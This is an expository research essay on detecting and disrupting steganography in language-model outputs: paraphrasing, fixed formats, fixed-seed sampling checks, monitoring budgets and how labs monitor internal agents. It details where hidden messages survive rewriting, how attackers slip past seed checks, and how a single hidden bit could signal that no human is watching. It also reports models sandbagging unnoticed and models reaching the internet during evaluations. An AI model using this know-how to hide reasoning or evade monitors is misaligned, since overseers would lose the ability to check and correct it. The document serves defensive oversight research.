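*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) recounts that censors reading private mail sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case one carried a secret. This could stop a hidden message even if the censors never found it. A monitor can similarly alter a language model's text, and it can also limit the model's choices or check that the server's sampling wasn't tampered with.

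### Replacing spare choices with noise

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can close a channel completely when he understands the covertext as well as the sender does and can separate the spare choices cleanly from the content. He can then replace those choices with noise. For example, if a model lists ten cities and their order doesn't matter, a program can shuffle the list, so that all 21.8 bits of entropy in the new order come from the shuffle rather than the model.

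When the choices and the content don't separate cleanly, the warden can reduce the hidden capacity but not eliminate it. If Alice can alter 5% of a picture without visible damage, the warden can too, but he doesn't know which 5% she used. Some of her changes therefore survive, and an error-correcting code can still recover a shorter message. The formula for forks in a reasoning trace also applies here, with $p$ as the share of bits that arrive correctly. The information per hidden bit falls to zero when 50% of the bits are wrong, because reading them is then no more accurate than guessing.

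Having another model paraphrase the text can raise the share of wrong bits to almost 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on the model trained to hide random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased that model's text under 13 prompts, some asking for minimal edits and others for a complete restructuring, the share of wrong bits rose from 12.8% to 48.7%.

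If the errors are independent, each hidden bit conveyed 0.45 bits of information before the paraphrase and about 0.0005 after it. With ideal error correction, a 128-bit secret would have needed about 160 tokens without paraphrasing and about 146,000 with it. But the training rewarded capacity and secrecy, not resistance to rewriting, so a sender prepared for paraphrasing might do better. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting roughly halved how often one agent recovered another's message, but the agents adapted over repeated rounds, and some rewrites changed facts.

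The best-known earlier estimate is dated because it relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) built several programs to hide information in text and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the output. Fewer than 3 bits per kilobyte of text survived in nearly every case, or fewer than 2 bits per answer. Open-ended answers from the small Llama-2 model in their tests had about 783 bits of entropy, so paraphrasing left less than 0.3% of the room for hidden information.

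*A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that when the sender and receiver share no secret key, the number of errors a warden must introduce to disrupt a hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. In a text 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many changes. This may not help against a model that rereads its own words, because the model's weights could serve as the shared key.

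### Rewriting everything or only suspicious text

Rewriting only the texts that a detector flags would leave most honest users' texts unchanged, but it would miss any hidden message that the detector misses. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared this approach with rewriting every text. They took 104 answers from two small open models and made versions of each with different kinds of hidden message. A third small model then rewrote either every answer or only the flagged ones.

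| When the model rewrites | Token-choice messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the answer | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags the answer | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

A message counts as "stopped" if the receiver failed to recover it in full. The detector missed the synonym messages partly because they were only one to four bits long. A better rewriter would not have helped, because almost none of these messages reached it under the cautious setting.

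Rewriting everything closes this gap but changes every honest answer. Dimgba and Williams compared the meaning of clean answers with that of their rewrites and found an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. They warn that such scores can't verify facts or code. Changing 1997 to 1979 in a history essay, for example, might hardly affect the score but would introduce a serious error.

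### What survives a rewrite

A good paraphrase keeps the facts, so it also keeps any message hidden in the choice of facts. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine an author who hides a message in the places a short story mentions and their order. Changing the places or their order could require a new plot. If a story mentions six of 20 equally likely towns, the choice and order of the towns have 24.7 bits of entropy. A paraphraser could scramble nearly all of the 750 bits in a 500-word story without changing those 24.7.

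Roger and Greenblatt divide a paraphraser's failures into two kinds. Sometimes the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a good alternative. A model that needs a large prime number for a cryptographic program might choose one that encodes a message, and a weaker paraphraser may be unable to generate another. Similarly, it may struggle to replace the examples used to illustrate an abstract idea. In other cases the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough. It may detect that the order of two function calls could carry information, but swapping them safely can require deep knowledge of the whole program.

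A stronger paraphraser would make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also be able to hide messages of its own. Roger and Greenblatt therefore assume a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and pass it on. They suggest penalising the original model for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an unusual example where a standard one would do, or a prime number that doesn't come from a common library.

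Rewriting does more damage when the exact wording matters. In the 2023 tests, paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of maths solutions but reduced scores on open-ended instructions by 8%. Rewritten code has to pass its tests again, and it may keep the original algorithm and division into functions, which could still carry hidden information. A rewritten poem might lose the rhymes and metre the user asked for. Translations and summaries are better suited to rewriting, because a monitor with the source text can check whether any facts changed.

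Rewriting also takes time. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output would add 50% to the delay but only 5% to the cost at October 2023 prices.

### Rewriting a reasoning trace

Rewriting a reasoning trace can stop a model from using information it hid there only if the rewrite replaces the original before the model continues. For a long trace, this could mean stopping the model many times. Rewriting only the monitor's copy does little, because the model can still read anything it hid in the original.

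At the 2023 rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10,000-token trace could still carry about 120 bits, if a token averages four characters. That is far less than the trace's 3,000 bits of entropy, but almost enough for a 128-bit key. Rewriting would disrupt hidden reasoning more, because the model must read back each intermediate value correctly before it can work out the next. Rewriting after every 500 tokens would leave at most about 6 bits from each stretch.

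A paraphraser that preserves the argument also keeps the model's choice of reasoning steps. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information hidden in the choice of steps survived ordinary paraphrasing better than information hidden in particular words. A paraphraser designed to counter this method removed much of the information hidden in the steps.

Anwar and colleagues tried to expose hidden reasoning without destroying it. They trained a small model to paraphrase traces from a simple coin-tracking task, and rewarded it when an outside model could use the paraphrase as well as the original model could. The reward also required that the original model still reach the same answer. This training nearly eliminated the outside model's disadvantage, while ordinary training without that reward did not. The task had only two possible answers, so the result shows that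 the approach can work but is little evidence of how it would perform on long traces.

Rewriting can also test for hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic collects traces from a trained model, has another model paraphrase them, and trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained useful hidden reasoning, but the paraphraser might also have dropped a useful step that wasn't hidden. If the first copy performs no better, the traces may still contain hidden reasoning that survived the paraphrase or that the base model never learned to use.

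### Fixed formats, sorting and length limits

Firewall designers faced the same problem with internet traffic, where a sender can hide bits in fields that receivers ignore. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2002) introduced minimal requisite fidelity, the level of detail that is enough for users but leaves nothing for a covert channel. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the known meaning of each field sets this level for structured data, such as network protocols, and for unstructured data it depends on human perception.

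Unlike a paragraph, a record with fixed fields is structured in this sense. The email-sorting job shows how much room a fixed format can remove. When the model's output for each email had a label, a confidence score, a one-sentence explanation and five fields in any order, it could hide about 145,000 bits a day across 10,000 emails.

| Part of the output | Bits per day before | New rule | Bits per day after |
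|---|---|---|---|
| Order of five fields | 69,000 | Software puts them in a fixed order | 0 |
| Confidence score | 23,000 | Ten-point bands, such as 80–89% | 0 |
| One-sentence explanation | 53,000 | At most 5 tokens instead of 20 | 13,000 |
| Label | 200 | No change | 200 |

The rules cut the total by about 91%, and dropping the explanation would leave only the 200 bits in the labels. The zero for confidence scores assumes that the reasonable values all fall in one band. If they straddled two, the model could still choose between them. The bands and the shorter explanation also remove information that reviewers use to find doubtful labels.

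Software should enforce fixed formats after the model has written its answer. A model told to sort a list can still put two items in the wrong order, but a sorting program discards whatever order the model chose. Sorting works for ingredients and database records, but it would ruin a ranking, a set of instructions or a story.

Removing invisible characters is another rule that is easy to apply. Dimgba and Williams's filter stopped every message hidden in such characters but none hidden in words. They recommend testing these filters on multilingual text before use, because some languages need the characters. Persian, for example, uses one inside ordinary words.

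Similar rules could also replace some of an agent's arbitrary choices. In the billing-error job, software could name the temporary files and always return the same number of lines, which would remove 335 of the nearly 1,500 bits. Making the agent open files in alphabetical order would remove another 500, but it might then read hundreds of irrelevant files before the useful one.

A length limit works on any task, but it may reduce capacity by less than it reduces length. Halving a text halves the capacity for a sender who can match the ordinary distribution exactly. Under the square root law, a sender who can't match it exactly loses only 29%. Early tokens also tend to have more entropy than later ones, so the half that remains may contain more than half of the total entropy. A limit on each message does little if the model sends thousands of them. A tight limit on a reasoning trace can also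 remove reasoning that a monitor needs to see.

### Re-running the model with the same seed

A fixed-seed check tests whether a text contains tokens that unmanipulated sampling would not have produced. Unlike rewriting and formatting, it leaves the text unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues describe this check for a company that suspects an attacker may control its server.

1. A secure log records each prompt, the response, the seed, the sampling settings and the version of the model.
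2. A trusted server picks some of these records at random. The attacker must not be able to predict which ones.
3. The trusted server runs the model once over the prompt and the recorded response, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It uses the seed to repeat each random draw and find the token that honest sampling would have given.
5. It compares that token with the one the customer received.

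Suppose the next token has a 60% chance of being "can", 30% of being "may" and 10% of being "might". One common sampler places these tokens along a line from 0 to 1, so that "can" covers 0 to 0.6, "may" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "might" covers the rest. If the seed gives 0.42, the token must be "can". An attacker who sends "may" to encode a bit produces a natural sentence, but a checker can use the seed to detect the substitution.

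Honest servers occasionally fail this comparison too. If the seed gives 0.5999, a tiny difference between two graphics processors can move the boundary and turn "can" into "may". The check therefore scores each token by how easily numerical noise could explain it. In the experiments, noise left about 2% of tokens undetermined. If each of these could be either of two tokens, 1,000 tokens of a tuned model's story can hide at most 20 bits from the check instead of 1,120.

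The third step feeds in the recorded response instead of generating a new one. Otherwise, a single benign mismatch would change the context for every later token, and the two texts would quickly diverge. Using the recorded response also saves money, because a model can process existing text several times as efficiently as it can write new text.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited the information an attacker could send to under 0.5%, slowing the attacker by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The theft would take one day only if the attacker could use every bit of the traffic. An attacker who needed the text to look ordinary would take much longer even without the check,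 so the check would slow that attacker by a smaller factor.

The false-positive rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below $10^{-2}$ (1%), but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$% (0.01%). If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest 500-token response would trigger an average of five false alarms at 1%, or one false alarm in every 20 responses at 0.01%. Investigating every alarm would be impractical at the higher rate.

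### Adding up evidence across responses

A monitor that never stops checking will eventually raise false alarms, even if its error rate is low. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 with a test that combines evidence from many responses and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

Their test looks for responses with a mismatch that numerical noise can't easily explain. Suppose 5% of honest responses contain one. In a simplified version, the monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.75 after each response with such a mismatch, and multiplies it by 0.75 after each response without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

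$$0.05 \times 5.75 + 0.95 \times 0.75 = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most one in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Three suspicious responses in a row bring the score to 190, and a fourth sets off the alarm. The full test averages seven such scores, which use different thresholds for a suspicious mismatch, and it allows another one-in-200 chance that the estimate of the honest rate was too low.

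The researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each of four open models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. No honest stream set off an alarm.

An attacker who knows the seed can limit substitutions to places where two tokens are nearly tied, so that they resemble honest mismatches. This attacker sends less information but is much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught all streams that leaked 0.026 bits per token, with a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none that leaked 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B had mismatches at 1.65% of tokens, compared with 0.55% for Qwen3-32B, which made the attacker's substitutions harder to distinguish from honest mismatches.

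At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take more than 200 trillion tokens. Leaking a 128-bit key would take about 4,200 tokens, or 15 responses of the average length in these tests. The check therefore protects a model's weights much better than it protects a password.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier classifier from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. The alarm fired on 98% to 100% of honest streams and on none of the streams from attackers without the seed. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine token labels into an alarm. But it shows that a security team can't simply act on every token labelled dangerous.

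The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the hardware resemble those the monitor used to estimate the honest rate. A company that changes its servers or attracts a different kind of customer would need to measure that rate again.

### When the model's own probabilities carry the message

Fixed-seed checks, which compare a model's output with the tokens a trusted copy draws from the same seed, detect a tampered server. They miss a message carried by the model's own probabilities, because the trusted copy would draw the same tokens.

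The trained model in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* is a sender of this kind. The researchers used AUC (area under the ROC curve) to measure how well classifiers could recognise its output. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random text with a hidden message a higher score than a random ordinary text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

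A classifier that read only the text reached an AUC of 0.62, which is too weak to accuse anyone over one answer. But if the scores are normally distributed and the texts are independent, averaging the scores of 25 texts from the same sender would raise the AUC to about 0.94, and averaging 100 would raise it above 0.99.

A classifier that read the model's full output scores, which cover every possible token at each position, reached 1.00, even though the model could make its text look nearly ordinary. This method requires access to those scores, which normally only the developer has. The researchers also knew which outputs contained messages. A developer who suspects a new model has no such labelled examples, and a classifier built for one trained model may not recognise another.

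## Comparing the tasks and deciding how closely to watch each

No monitor can read everything with equal care, so someone has to choose which tasks to read most closely. In the table, M marks a measured figure, C a figure calculated from others, and A an assumption. The column on arbitrary choices contains rough judgements, because researchers have measured entropy far more often than they have counted such choices.

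| Task | Bits per token | Typical length | Bits per response | Arbitrary choices | Evidence that models can use the room | What survives rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email label | 0.02 (A) | 1 token (A) | 0.02 (C) | Borderline cases only | Judges passed on preferences without trying to | The label |
| Translation of a page | 0.26 (A) | 500 tokens (A) | 130 (C) | Few | A paraphraser passed on a preference without trying to | Very little |
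| Program | 0.08–0.23 (M, if in nats) | 1,000 tokens (A) | 84–231 (C) | Some, such as names and libraries | Little direct evidence | Algorithm, libraries, division into functions |
| 500-word story | 1.12 (M) | 667 tokens (C) | 750 (C) | Some, such as names and places | One specially trained model hid 1.8 bits per token in its text | Plot and places |
| Reasoning trace | 0.30 (M) | 10,000 tokens (A) | 3,000 (C) | Few, since most of the freedom is in wording | Indirect, from tests of control over traces | Choice of steps |
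| Knapsack answer | 5 per packing (C) | 24 packings (M) | 120 (C) | Nearly all | GPT-5.5 hid a 24-step calculation | The packings |
| Agent's tool calls | 0.7 per call (C) | 2,000 calls (A) | 1,470 (C) | Many | Inferred from the knapsack tests | Actions, such as which file to open |

The measurements come from different models at different temperatures, so small gaps between rows mean little. Even counting only the large gaps, the tasks rank differently in each column. A story has nearly four times as many bits per token as a reasoning trace, but the trace has four times as many bits in total because it is 15 times as long. The knapsack answer has less room than either, but the evidence that a model can hide reasoning is strongest for that task.

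Paraphrasing changes the ranking of the tasks again. At the survival rate in the 2023 paraphrasing tests, a 10,000-token trace keeps about 120 bits of hidden information and a story keeps about 8, plus 25 if the story's six towns carry information. An agent's tool calls would keep about 530 bits, even if software named the temporary files and fixed the number of lines to read, and another model reworded the searches. Most of those bits are in the order in which the agent opens files, which a paraphraser can't change.

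The total room for hidden information also depends on how often a model does each task. Anthropic has found that software engineering makes up about half of the agent activity on its public API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. One story has as much entropy as three to nine of the programs in the table, so a company that writes ten programs for every story has more total room in its code. But those bits add up to one long message only if the same receiver can collect them. The monitor also has trouble putting them together, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session.

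### The covert-channel limits of the 1980s

Computer security engineers faced a similar decision about covert channels, which let one program pass information to another in violation of the system's security policy. For example, a program with access to secret files might signal to another program by using up a shared resource or leaving it free. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria for secure computers that the US Department of Defense adopted as a standard in 1985, sorts these channels by speed.

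A channel faster than 100 bits per second counts as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Channels slower than 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Under the guideline, administrators should be able to audit, where possible, any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, which is a tenth of the acceptable limit.

The guideline allows slow channels because closing them can slow the whole system. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, illustrate this with a database in which 15 users must all accept an update before it goes through. One user can signal to another by accepting or refusing. By their formulas, if the system makes users refuse at random 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But honest users then need an average of nearly five attempts to make an update.

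Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, an agent takes ten hours to make its 2,000 tool calls, and an email sorter handles 10,000 messages a day.

| Text | Maximum bits per second | Result under the 1985 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 56 | Too fast for most settings |
| Reasoning trace | 15 | Too fast for most settings |
| Translation | 13 | Too fast for most settings |
| Program | 4–12 | Too fast for most settings |
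| Agent's tool calls | 0.04 | Acceptable, no audit needed |
| Email labels | 0.002 | Acceptable, no audit needed |

Agents' tool calls could carry a 128-bit key in under an hour, but a company that followed the limits literally would ignore those calls and audit every bedtime story.

The limits transfer badly partly because a rate per second depends on the hardware. Doubling a server's speed to 100 tokens per second doubles the rate for every story, though each story can still hide only the same number of bits. A company may also run thousands of conversations at once, and two stories written at the same time would together exceed 100 bits per second. Whether to add their rates depends on whether one receiver sees both stories.

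The figures for text are also upper limits that only an attacker in control of the sampler could approach. Operating systems showed a similar gap between theoretical and practical capacity. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes channels based on processor scheduling that could reach 5 to 300 bits per second. In practice, these channels are hard to use because other programs add noise and the sender has little control over the schedule.

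The same guide states that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and recommends setting limits according to the threat. In one of its two examples, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image about every 200 seconds, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The guide describes that threat as negligible, partly because such long use would be easy to spot in the audit records.

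The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The acceptable rate for the images is five million times higher. Even the email labels slightly exceed the stricter limit, since at 200 bits a day they could carry such a key in 7.7 hours.

### Watching the tasks with the most capacity

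A company could divide its monitoring among tasks in proportion to how much information a model could hide in each. This capacity is a useful guide because it doesn't depend on the model's skill or honesty. For example, a model can't hide a 128-bit key in a 32-token translation with 8 bits of entropy while keeping the translation's usual statistics. The company can estimate the limit before it deploys the model, and the estimate stays valid even if somebody discovers a better way to hide information.

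Capacity is also the right measure when the secret is large. Sending a one-terabyte file would take more than ten billion stories at 750 bits each. A company worried only about theft of its model's weights could therefore focus on the services with the most total entropy and largely ignore the email sorter.

But capacity says little about short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that gets slower each time it is used. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. After $n$ bits, the average rate is

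$$\frac{n}{2^n - 1}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. It can still deliver 4 bits perfectly in 15 units of time. They also describe a channel that sends 100 bits in the first moment and then only noise. Its capacity is zero as well, because capacity is a long-run average.

Dividing monitoring effort by capacity also focuses most of it on text where the model may be unable to use the available room to hide information. A long reasoning trace would always rank near the top, even if tests showed that the model could control almost none of its wording.

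### Watching the tasks with the most at stake

Moskowitz and Kang propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage the system's owner will tolerate, given a message's length, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. They set no universal numbers, but suggest a stricter criterion for more sensitive information.

A channel that needs a week to leak a key is harmless if the key expires after eight hours. A key that arrives 90% correct, however, may be as damaging as a perfect copy. If 13 bits of a 128-bit key are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, about 2 × 10¹⁷ keys are left to try, compared with 3 × 10³⁸ for someone who knows nothing about the key. The smaller search is practical for some attackers.

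Some dangerous messages are far shorter than a key. One agent might only need to tell another whether a human is reviewing the job, which takes a single bit. A company that monitored each service according to how much information it could hide might barely watch the channel carrying that message.

A single bit fits into nearly any response, including a borderline email label, so the company can't judge a task's stakes from the text it produces. It has to ask what the model knows, what a receiver could do with that information and who can read the output. The National Computer Security Center treats the last question as decisive in some cases. It suggests that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a system that handles only Secret and Top Secret information, provided that nothing can leak below the Secret level.

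Dividing tasks by stakes also relies on someone listing the secrets correctly. The company may know that its agent holds a billing password but overlook what the model learned in training. It would then not monitor stories, because their prompts contain nothing sensitive, even though the model's weights could contain sensitive information.

### Watching what models have shown they can do

A third approach is to test each model and watch the tasks where it manages to hide information. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains how such tests could support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must show that the model cannot do dangerous tasks without its reasoning trace, and that the monitor will catch any reasoning in the trace that would make them possible.

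Researchers test the monitor by giving the model increasing amounts of help to evade it. They explain how the monitoring works, suggest strategies, provide unmonitored space for planning, and finally train the model against the monitor. Schulz argues that a model monitored in wide deployment should fail to evade the monitor even with every kind of help a prompt can give, because it will eventually read about hiding methods, including in research papers. If the model still fails, the company has a reason to spend its effort elsewhere.

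This approach wastes the least time on abilities the model doesn't have. Ranking tasks by entropy would have put the knapsack answers, where GPT-5.5 could hide a calculation, close to the chat answers, where trying to hide one brought no reliable gain.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. It could pretend to be incapable, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also avoid succeeding during training, so that the training never reinforces the skill. Schulz regards this as a possibly critical weakness because, when he wrote in October 2025, no experiments had validated methods for preventing it. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform without its monitor noticing. Even if the model does its best, the result can quickly go out of date, because hidden reasoning can appear suddenly during training.

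### One budget divided three ways

Suppose a company has 100 hours a week for expert review of four services, and that the agents' traces total 60,000 bits per job. The company estimates that a leak of a short secret would cost it $800,000 from the agents, $150,000 from the translations and $50,000 from the emails. The story writer has no access to secrets. In tests, hidden messages got past the monitor in 60% of agent jobs, 30% of stories, 10% of translations and none of the email labels. These costs and success rates are invented. Each column divides the hours in proportion to one measure.

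| Service | Work per week | Maximum bits per week | Hours by capacity | Hours by stakes | Hours by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,000 stories | 750,000 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent jobs | 10 jobs | 615,000 | 41 | 80 | 60 |
| Translation | 1,000 pages | 131,000 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Email labels | 70,000 emails | 1,400 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |

Every measure gives the agents at least 41 hours, so the company can commit those hours before deciding which measure to use. The measures differ mostly on the stories, which get anywhere from 0 to 50 hours. The company most needs to find out whether the story writer really has nothing worth leaking.

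A leak requires both a valuable secret and a model able to hide it, so the hours can be divided by stakes multiplied by ability, but it would be safer to guarantee each service a minimum. In this example, reserving five of the 100 hours for each service and dividing the other 80 by stakes and ability would give the agents about 83 hours. Without the minimum, the agents would get 97 hours and the stories and emails none. That would put too much trust in the two zeros, since a test can miss an ability and a list of secrets can be incomplete.

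### Measuring what hidden content is worth

Anwar and colleagues offer a way to measure stakes and ability together. Their "steganographic gap" compares how much a text helps a receiver, which may understand the hidden content, with how much it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. It doesn't estimate how many hidden bits could fit in the text.

Both models attempt the same task with and without the text. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is the receiver's improvement and $I_{\text{sen}}$ is the sentinel's, the gap is

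$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap:

$$\widetilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

When the text helps the receiver, a normalised gap of 0 means it helps both models equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver.

Under this measure, one important bit can count for more than thousands of useless ones. Suppose both models must predict a coin toss, and the trace secretly reveals the result. The receiver's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% while the sentinel's stays at 50%, so the normalised gap is 1. If the trace instead hid 3,000 random bits unrelated to the toss, neither model would improve and the test would detect nothing.

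The researchers tried the measure on constructed cases because current models were too bad at hiding their reasoning to provide natural ones. In one experiment, they scrambled a growing share of the words in a trace before showing it to the sentinel, and the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In another, they trained small models to track a coin using code words. When the sentinel knew some of the receiver's code words, the trace improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37, giving a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the code words.

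In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a secret trigger in a program. The sentinel had to recover the trigger from the trace. The gap grew as the training set increased from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family share patterns that help them read one another's encoded reasoning. A company that tried only one sentinel could therefore get a misleading answer. Sentinels also did better with more time to think, and some worked out the code in the coin task.

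The choice of task matters just as much. When the researchers scrambled the words of maths solutions but left the numbers readable, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, but the gap for noticing whether the trace mentioned being in a test rose sharply. An auditor who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong with these traces.

The measure can also clear text that a human reader might find suspicious. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications from a biased data set in which every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted. The model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively, without naming their nationality. But an untrained sentinel predicted the loan decision just as accurately from the summaries, at about 88%. Any capable model could detect the bias, so it didn't count as steganography.

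The gap is useful to a company deciding how to divide its review hours because it needs no reference for what innocent traces look like, and it can reveal a message even if the wording has exactly its usual statistics. To measure it, the company must be able to replay the text to both models and safely observe what they do. The gap also misses messages whose effects come later, such as an instruction for an agent to act next month.

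A receiver could sandbag here too, by pretending that the text didn't help. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because a model that ignored its own trace would look odd. To hide the gap, the receiver would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the company could keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several. Nobody has shown that the test works against a model that is trying to cheat, and the experiments cover mainly maths, exam questions, coin tracking and programming. They didn't measure the gap for a story or a 2,000-call agent job, so the results can't yet fill another column of the comparison table.

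### How laboratories spread their monitoring

When AI companies wrote about monitoring coverage in 2026, they mainly discussed the agents they use for their own work, which have access to code, computers and training runs. Allocating monitoring by stakes would lead to roughly the same focus. The monitoring is often offline, meaning that another model reads a transcript after the agent has acted and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

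OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents normally reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning trace and tool results, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In March 2026, less than 0.1% of that traffic was outside its coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers from the two AI safety organisations later found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and put its coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's is for coding agents and METR's is for internal agents in general. OpenAI was also expanding the system at the time.

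Anthropic monitors some types of traffic more fully than others. One of its two offline monitors reads every extended-thinking response from common agent software, while other traffic is sampled. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers blocking classifiers, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, and that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them.

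Reviewing transcripts afterward can cover an enormous amount of text. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. But an internet connection is much easier to search for than a message hidden in the choice between two ordinary words.

High overall coverage can still leave a whole category of traffic unwatched. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access to the models there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents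 with access to sensitive resources.

Outsiders can't tell from the published figures how well the monitoring works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might cause. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

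The missing steps could make a large difference. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of traffic and flags 90% of the attacks it reads. If later filters pass on 60% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, the company will catch

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 39\%$$

of attacks, even though both of the figures it is most likely to publish are 90%. GovAI asks companies to report the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reaches reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate and the delay before detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones.

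METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relying only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company regularly publish figures on how well it oversees its agents and give outside evaluators much deeper access.

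Reading every transcript would not be enough to find hidden messages if the monitor judged each one separately. A change in the order in which an agent opens files becomes suspicious only over hundreds of choices. If the jobs are short, the monitor would have to keep counts across jobs and know that the same agent had done them all.
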